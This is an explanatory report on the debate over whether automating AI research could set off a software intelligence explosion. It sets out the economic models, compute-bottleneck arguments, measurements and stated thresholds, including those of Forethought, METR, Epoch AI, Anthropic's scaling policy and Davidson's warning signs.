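# What observations would settle the dispute over a software intelligence explosion

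## What the two sides disagree about

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes those systems better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of computer chips stays the same. The broader idea dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), lists Good's passage first, followed by more than two dozen later attempts to name the same thing. Skeptics have often answered that a machine clever enough to design better chips would still have to wait for factories to make them. The software version avoids that wait because new software runs on chips a company already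 owns.

Some researchers think a software intelligence explosion could well follow once AI systems can do all the work of an AI laboratory. Others expect a shortage of computing power, harder problems or the need for human judgement to keep progress steadier. The argument grew sharper in November 2026 with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that Anthropic's Claude models were improving about twice as fast as a year before.

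### Where progress comes from, and how the loop would work

AI developers can improve their models by using more computing power ("compute") and data or by developing better software, according to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). The first approach produced GPT-3, which was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2 but could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Software covers nearly everything else, including the structure of the neural network, the training method, the choice of data, the later fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model use tools or work through a long task.

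Better software often lets developers train an AI system to the same standard with less compute, which researchers call a rise in algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Developers can use less compute or train a larger, more capable model, and they generally prefer the larger model.

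The software comes from research, which needs people with ideas and chips to test them on. Laboratories use training compute for the final run that produces a model, experiment compute for trial runs, and inference compute to run finished models for customers or for their own research.

Now suppose that AI systems can do every task in that research. A laboratory runs many copies of its best model as researchers. They find a way to get the same performance from less compute, so the same chips can run more copies, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which works against this loop. Eth and Davidson illustrate these two forces with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers the chips can run.

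| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if the loop fizzles | Months taken | Papers needed, if it explodes | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the cases differ in whether each doubling takes more or less than twice the work of the one before. Economists express this as the returns to research (r), which is above 1 if each doubling takes less than twice the work. In the explosive case, where r is above 1, the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point the arithmetic gives infinite progress. Physical limits would stop progress before then, though nobody knows how far off they are.

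The toy model leaves out what Eth and Davidson regard as the two main obstacles, which are the need for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model. All the past software gains they draw on came in years when compute was growing, so the added chips may account for much of those gains. They answer that better software also reduces the compute experiments need, and that small trials can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. On training time, they suggest that a laboratory could split a 30-fold gain in efficiency, making the run three times shorter and the model effectively ten times larger. These replies show that there are ways around the obstacles in theory, but how well they would work with a fixed supply of chips is uncertain. Eth and Davidson themselves say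 only that an explosion is "at least decently likely" under those conditions.

### Three claims that tend to merge

Most people in this debate accept that AI already speeds up AI research. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist who doubts that an explosion is coming, grants this at the start of *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). On this point, the two sides disagree about how large the speed-up is and how fast it is growing.

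A bolder claim is that full automation would bring a large one-off jump in the speed of software progress. Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, and Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough compute to train a frontier model in 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. Their ballpark figure is that software efficiency might then double every month or two, compared with roughly every six months when they wrote. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland support the same claim by imagining a laboratory with the usual compute but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects that laboratory to fall far behind should also expect one with many fast automated researchers to pull far ahead.

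The jump may not come all at once. Eth and Davidson allow that the first systems able to do everything a researcher does might need thousands of seconds of computing for each second of human thought. At that rate, ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand experts. "Full automation" also covers several stages. Ajeya Cotra of METR distinguishes three: machines can barely keep a field going without people, losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people, and removing the people would raise output. A big jump is plausible at the last stage and much less so at the first.

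The two sides disagree about a further claim, that the loop would keep accelerating by itself with no additional chips. Greenblatt and Mallen call this a "software-only singularity", which they define roughly as faster-than-exponential growth that comes solely from AI systems adding research labour while research compute stays fixed. One can believe in the jump without believing this further claim. In Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, for example, compute keeps growing at its usual steady rate and no explosion occurs, but automation still makes software progress faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, puts that gain at two to three times.

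A software intelligence explosion requires each gain in capability to speed up research enough to bring the next gain sooner. Evidence that AI speeds up research today does not establish this. If a tool makes every researcher twice as fast and the figure then stays at two, progress is faster but does not keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at 9%. Naam, whose chart of the feedback loop's strength links to the same model, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues present their figure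 as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and Naam writes that he could well be wrong.

A loop that falls short today may not fall short next year, and Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the return has been rising. A loop that starts to accelerate may also stop. They describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one component of the software until another component, or a natural ceiling, limits further progress. For example, if the low-level code that drives the chips already gets half of the possible performance out of them, automated research can at most double that performance.

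### Why "recursive self-improvement" settles nothing

The most popular phrase in the debate, "recursive self-improvement", blurs these claims. In a METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill observe that people agree only that it means feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

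Recursive self-improvement has already begun under the loosest definition of the term, but Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that it had not begun under theirs. The difference is in the definition, and no fact about any laboratory is in dispute. Autonomy and acceleration are also separate properties. The fizzling laboratory in the toy model is fully autonomous but still slows down, while people working with ever better assistants could in principle produce an accelerating loop and remain part of it. Clark has since split the term into a "maximalist" version, with an autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of the laboratories compounds.

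Cunningham and colleagues drop the term for technical purposes and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also differ. In their paper it means capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, meant software advances alone producing several years of progress in one. Five years of progress in twelve months, followed by a slowdown, would be an explosion only under Ho and Whitfill's definition.

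### From a saved hour to faster AI

Much of the evidence in the dispute comes from measurements at different points on one chain. The time AI saves on tasks contributes to research uplift, which is how many times more research work people get done with AI tools than without them. Uplift contributes to the speed of software progress, which contributes to overall acceleration, meaning how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in some stated earlier period. A measurement at one point cannot stand in for one at another, because some of the gain is lost at each step and other factors may add to it.

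Speeding up one task speeds up research by less, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If coding fills half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the same week's work still takes 55% of the time, an uplift of about 1.8. Lambert explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture that ties the total speed-up to the share of the work that can run in parallel. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to keep the work that lies between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. AI also lets people attempt projects they would otherwise have skipped, but those are usually worth less than the ones they would have chosen first. Survey answers can therefore depend on whether the question is about speed or value. A survey by METR (2026) asked about the value of work, and respondents put the gain from AI at 1.3 times for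 March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR has doubts about the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest ones, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings of a gap between perceived and actual productivity.

Uplift only partly turns into software progress, because researchers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in researchers, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by what a laboratory spends on each. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, 3% more labour with no more compute would produce about 1% more effort, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas would further reduce the resulting progress. But abundant AI labour could save compute by catching bugs before experiments run. A fruitful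 new method can also make everyone's progress easier for a while, as Davidson thinks reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) recently did. Software then improves faster even without uplift, so faster progress does not show on its own that AI caused it.

The last step, from faster software progress to faster overall progress, dilutes the effect again. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, software has to improve three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress while compute grows at its old rate. Compute can also speed up progress for reasons unrelated to automated research. When Anthropic's scores on the Epoch index jumped, Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*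 that the company might have caught up with rivals, or used unusually large amounts of compute on one round of training and so brought forward gains it could not repeat. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, therefore requires both that overall progress run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and that automation be a plausible cause.

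Measures of worker productivity and of AI progress can differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive with it, while the company's benchmark index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Both figures could be roughly accurate. The index is limited because benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google is far below what the benchmark trends imply.

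### Who holds which view

Davidson and Eth, of the research organisation Forethought, have made the most explicit economic case that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI to progress quickly from superhuman coders to superhuman researchers and then to superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, lower than their estimate. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks automation would greatly speed up progress even without a runaway, and he considers a runaway an important further possibility. Cotra believes AI is already accelerating research dramatically and that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

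Among skeptics, writers for Epoch AI are most closely associated with the objection about compute. Ho and Whitfill warned that a shortage of experiment compute could stall the loop, and called for experiments to test this. Their colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of the value of AI will come from automating the wider economy rather than research. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden leap. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but predicts that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential, because similar agents repeat the same ideas, single metrics make poor targets, and people still decide who gets the chips. Narayanan thinks that even fully automating individual tasks would cause no discontinuity, because the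 human work between them would remain the bottleneck.

Several of the people closest to the evidence take a middle position. Whitfill, who raised the compute objection at Epoch AI, also co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that finds the loop too weak at present but does not rule out an acceleration soon. Davidson wrote in November 2026 that the question "still could go either way". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds true runaway growth harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and draws attention to growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. He shows that unless the time needed for one pass through the loop, from one generation of AI to the next, shrinks rapidly towards zero, progress may speed up for as long as the loop lasts without ever becoming a singularity.

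## What the economic models predict and which measurements would tell them apart

Economic models reduce much of this dispute to a few numbers. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates how suddenly AI takes over AI research, how much progress speeds up at first, and whether it then keeps accelerating.

### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

The simplest model is one that growth economists already use for ordinary research. In the version that Davidson and Houlden built at Forethought, S stands for the level of AI software, L for research labour, C for experiment compute and E for total research effort:

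rate of improvement in S = a × E^λ × S^(1−β)

E = L^α × C^(1−α)

The constant a only sets the units. The exponent β reflects how improvements get harder to find, and α is the weight on labour relative to compute. The exponent λ is the parallel-work penalty, which arises because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6, doubling research effort raises the pace by only about half.

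Full automation closes the loop. AI systems now supply the labour, so L rises in step with S, while C stays where it was. Putting this into the equations and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Software progress therefore accelerates only if the returns to research, r = λα/β, are greater than 1. Davidson and Houlden's middle values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which makes r 1.2. They made several adjustments to data about past progress to get that estimate, and their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

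The same algebra shows how quickly progress speeds up or fades:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = λα

With p at 0.3, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 9% more if r is 0.7. The toy laboratory whose AI researchers wrote one paper a month had no parallel-work penalty and no need for compute, so its p was 1. Its doubling times fell by a quarter at every step in the case where r was about 1.7, and rose by a half in the case where r was about 0.6. The change is much more gradual with Davidson and Houlden's middle values, under which software has to double twenty times before the pace of progress doubles.

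### A large first year without a runaway

Automation causes an initial jump in the speed of software progress whether or not r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. In their model, the 30-fold rise in numbers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast. The 30-fold rise in thinking speed is not subject to the parallel-work penalty and makes progress 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. Estimates based on researchers' guesses came to 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden settled on a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy gains.

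They also assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where one doubling means any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. An eightfold speed-up cuts that to about eleven days. Running their rule forward from there, with r held constant, gives these totals:

| Months after full automation | Software doublings at the old pace | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
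| 1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.3 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 10.2 | 16 | 22.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 15.5 | 32 | no finite answer |

With r at 0.7, software doubles more than fifteen times in the first year, nearly four years of software progress at the old pace. On Davidson and Houlden's even split between software and compute, that is about two years of overall progress from software alone. With an initial speed-up of 32 times, it would be about three and a half years of overall progress, even though progress would be slowing from the first month. So a year of very fast progress would not show that r is above 1. Doubling times that shrink after the initial jump would be evidence of that, but the table's columns are almost identical after one month.

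In the last column, the doubling times add up to about eleven months, at which point the calculated software level becomes infinite. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by assuming a ceiling on software, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above its level at full automation, and lowering r with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. This also reduces the figures for r = 0.7. They estimate the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how much better than a brain an algorithm could be, and they call it a massive uncertainty.

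They then ran many simulations with values drawn from their ranges. In about 60% of them, software alone produced at least three years of overall progress within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten. The first figure includes runs in which r never exceeded 1, so it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration.

### The compute objection as a formula

The simple model already takes a side on compute. It multiplies labour and compute together, so more labour always helps, however few chips there are. Skeptics doubt this, and economists have a standard formula that allows for both views. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

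Y = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of software progress and w is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to the simple model, which multiplies the two inputs. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. L^ρ then approaches zero as labour grows without limit, leaving only the compute term. The table sets today's labour, compute and pace to 1, weights the two inputs equally, and holds compute fixed while labour grows.

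| Research labour | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 4 | 2 |

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour, the pace of progress in the most optimistic and most pessimistic columns differs by about 6%, which is too little for any survey or benchmark trend to detect. At ten times the labour the gap is large enough to notice, and at a hundred times the optimistic column's pace is five times the pessimistic one's. Today's modest speed-ups are therefore compatible with almost any view about compute, and will remain so until laboratories use much more AI labour.

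Skeptics argue that σ is probably low. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson describes the version of this argument from writers at Epoch AI, who pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.4 and caps software progress at roughly six times today's pace. Ideas would keep getting harder to find while extra labour added less and less, so progress would slow again. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

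### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks these estimates are only weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods also find values closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Human firms might need decades, but Davidson expects that fast-thinking AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

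The estimates also cover only what happens when firms hire more workers, not what happens when workers become smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. They were judging their own profession, but their guess concerns the kind of change a software intelligence explosion involves.

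His more important reply starts from the point that better software lets each experiment use less compute, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs produce useful results, and that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving.

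This reply changes the algebra as well as the estimate. If better software raises AI labour and the number of useful experiments in equal proportion, doubling both doubles output whatever σ is, and the ceiling disappears. In the simple model, the condition for acceleration loosens from λα > β to λ > β. On Davidson and Houlden's middle values, the ratio of the left side to the right rises from 1.2 to 2.4. Much therefore depends on how small an experiment can be while still predicting results at full scale, and some of the evidence on this counts against Davidson. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

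Davidson also finds the implied ceilings on the speed of software progress implausibly low. If σ is 0.7, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress tenfold. He thinks they could, by designing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and optimising every layer of the software, and he notes that a washing-machine factory offers few such opportunities. This is a judgement about what very capable researchers could do, and he concedes that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling. He also argues that there may be several routes to better AI, including scaffolding and better training data, and that a shortage of compute would have to hold back all of them.

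He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would not slow an explosion until its later stages. The table somewhat weakens this conclusion, since the results for those two values already differ threefold at a thousand times the labour. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

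### Where the formula starts

The formula also has a problem that does not depend on the value of σ. Equal weights assume that a little more labour and a little more compute would help equally today, and the ceilings are calculated from that starting point. In a world with today's chips but only one slow researcher, someone who assumed equal weights and a ρ of −0.5 would conclude that adding researchers could never make progress more than four times faster. Real laboratories are far more than four times faster than that researcher would be. Someone with today's researchers but only an abacus could make the same mistake about adding compute.

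Since 2012 the compute available for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, the extra compute should by now be nearly worthless without more people, and laboratories should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but that share is not shrinking.

A defender of the formula has two answers. First, laboratories pay very high salaries and also want more chips, so neither input is a hard bottleneck at present, and equal weights are a fair guess. Second, if the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, it has not grown by anything like eight orders of magnitude, so the historical objection is much weaker. Together, these arguments weigh against a very low σ when compute means raw chips, but they are much less decisive when it means large experiments. Ho and Whitfill,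 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reasonably complain that the argument rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

### Whether today's loop sustains itself

The models so far start from full automation, which no laboratory has reached. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough at whatever level of automation exists. They follow one improvement around the loop and multiply three responses, which must come to more than 1:

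return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. For the last response they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points when effective training compute doubles. Given these two values, whether the model predicts an explosion depends on the middle response, and the threshold is 15% for each index point.

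The 9% estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively found any gain from AI on engineering work. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken an uplift of roughly ten times. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

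However, a return to research of 0.7 would raise the threshold to about 22%, and a return of 1.2 would lower it to about 13%. The assumption that the gain was spread evenly matters more. If the whole fourfold gain had arrived over the last eight points, it would amount to 19% a point, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average over two years is a poor guide to the latest models. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and name the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. The result is best read as weak evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026.

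The paper also describes how a loop could pass the test and still produce less than expected. The loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, so AI could advance quickly at optimisation and other work that a computer can check while its broader abilities lag. Some algorithms also help only with enough training compute. In an extreme case, software gains would continue only until they needed more chips than were available. Past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, though this may be because laboratories with growing compute had no reason to look for methods that suit a fixed amount.

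Faster progress can also come from outside the software loop. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to make still better models. A company's progress could accelerate this way for years without a software intelligence explosion, so a test of the software loop has to separate out growth in compute.

### Two conditions instead of one

The simple model treats a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the model's single measure of software with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and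 efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same inference compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the effective number of AI researchers never grows. Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1.

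For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This had been doubling every 131 days, and Tadepalli credits software with 46% of the growth. Tadepalli also assumes a split of research work between short and long tasks, under which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

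Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span conflicting studies. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws is more robust.

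The capability side is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that an AI model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and that results on METR's test tasks carry over to real research. Tadepalli's economic model also leaves out experiment compute, so it does not address the main skeptical objection, and adding another scarce input would make an explosion harder to reach. But it treats superhuman research judgement only as extra efficiency and never allows research to become fully automated, so it could understate the chances of an explosion.

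Tadepalli's result is compatible with the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while Tadepalli asks where the growth rate would eventually head if past relationships continued. A loop could fail to sustain itself now and still meet Tadepalli's long-run condition.

### What to measure

Each approach points to a different measurement, and several of them need data that only the laboratories hold.

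| Approach | What to measure | What would point towards an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model (Forethought) | Successive doubling times of software after the initial jump, with compute growth removed | Doubling times keep shrinking |
| Compute formula (Forethought) | Pace of progress at very different ratios of labour to compute | Large additions of labour keep raising the pace |
| Feedback today (Cunningham and colleagues) | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, spending on each research input, and research effort gained per index point | More than about 15% extra effort per point |
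| Two conditions (Tadepalli) | Fall in the inference compute needed for a fixed task, compared with growth in research effort | Efficiency grows faster than effort, and capability also passes its test |

Efficiency growth matters most among Tadepalli's inputs. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of this growth range from about 9% a year, for gains that do not depend on scale, to more than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for the training compute of recent models, which would help narrow the range. They also ask how much research spending goes to people, data, experiments and inference, and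 what share of technical advances AI produces.

Measuring σ looks harder, because nobody can yet add a hundred times more AI labour to a laboratory. But the formula depends on the ratio of labour to compute, so taking away nine-tenths of a team's compute creates the same imbalance as giving it ten times the labour. If labour and compute have equal weights, the team's pace should fall to 32% of normal at ρ = 0 and to 18% at ρ = −1. Researchers interviewed for the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would be 40% slower, or at 60% of their normal pace. That is higher than every column of the table predicts, so either labour carries more than half the weight or the researchers underestimated how much they rely on compute, including the compute used for their colleagues' experiments.

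A trial would be better than a guess. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would be expensive, but using AI labour in place of people would reduce the cost. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help establish the current weights but could not settle σ, because the rival values of ρ predict nearly the same progress from a doubling. Asking about ten or a hundred times the labour would separate them better, though managers would have much less experience on which to base their answers.

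## What each side says would change its mind

Measurements can settle the dispute only if each side says beforehand how it would interpret the results. One company and a few researchers have put thresholds in writing. Others have said which way a finding would shift their view without giving a number, and sometimes they state no test, so readers have to infer one from the argument.

### Davidson's warning signs

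Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, named two warning signs in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. The first is that AI helps a laboratory make three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 rate, in under 18 months. The second is that AI systems complete a wide range of difficult research tasks on their own, with tasks that resemble real AI research as closely as possible. He proposed that a laboratory that saw either sign should pause unless it had protections in place, such as external oversight and security that could withstand a hostile state.

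He expected AI to speed up research gradually, in which case the speed sign would give enough warning. He added the ability sign in case a single new model took a laboratory from very little acceleration to a dangerous amount. Staff surveys and randomised trials would help show whether AI had caused the faster progress or whether it was a blip.

Both signs are warnings, but neither would settle the dispute, because a pace that has doubled might not keep rising. A laboratory that has seen neither sign may simply have models that are still too weak, so their absence is only weak evidence against an explosion. The fizzle-or-explode test from the toy laboratory, which Davidson also presented in the talk, can give evidence for or against an explosion.

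He also described an extreme form of the objection he had heard from economists, that progress could never run more than two or three times faster, however much AI labour a laboratory added. He himself worried about a tenfold speed-up in software progress. This suggests the disagreement could be tested before full automation. Progress well past three times the old pace, with compute growing as before, would refute the extreme objection, while a pace that stayed near two or three times the old one as AI labour kept growing would support it.

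### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a formal threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company can reach it in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could find "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

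- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

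Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in version 3.1 that April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was unclear. A footnote now gives an example in which a normal year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean about 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. The same example can be compared with Davidson's speed sign.

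| Case | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in software efficiency | Combined growth | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year in Anthropic's example | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Davidson's speed sign | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's threshold, reached through software | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
| The same pace, reached through compute | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |

Davidson's sign would therefore appear first, unless the two baselines differ greatly. As the last row shows, a company could double its pace by buying chips, so Anthropic needs a condition about what caused the speedup.

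"Plausible" is a low bar for that condition. It suits a company deciding when to strengthen its precautions, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But a skeptic could agree that Anthropic had crossed the threshold and still doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up. A company could also cross the threshold while its compute was growing, so crossing it would not show that software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's investigation shows that it already has.

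### What would move those who expect acceleration

Greenblatt has put the chance that a software-only runaway is feasible at roughly 50%. By a runaway he means effective compute rising more than 500-fold above its trend, which he equates with roughly five years of algorithmic progress. His estimate depends heavily on how much of the past improvement in algorithms came from researchers' labour and how much from their growing supply of chips. He considers a runaway unlikely if it was almost all chips, but if it was almost all labour, the historical returns to labour look good. He would most like to see an Epoch AI estimate for language models specifically, with figures from the companies on algorithmic gains, staff numbers and experiment compute. He thought the companies were somewhat unlikely to provide them.

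Heavy spending on chips would not count against Greenblatt's view because, as he points out, a software-only runaway could be feasible while laboratories were also buying far more hardware. "With chips held fixed" describes what software could do alone. Nobody can therefore infer the answer from a company's overall progress without first estimating how much the new chips contributed.

The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, depends on a chain of milestones that people can check against events. In April 2025, Lambert explained in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* why he did not expect the scenario to come true, and Greenblatt set out the chain in a comment on that post. AI that could do all research engineering would make AI research about five times faster. Getting from there to AI that outperforms people at all AI research would take about five years of unaided human work,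 but much less with AI's help. A fifth of a laboratory's compute could then run 200,000 of these AI researchers at 40 times human speed, and AI research would go about 25 times faster.

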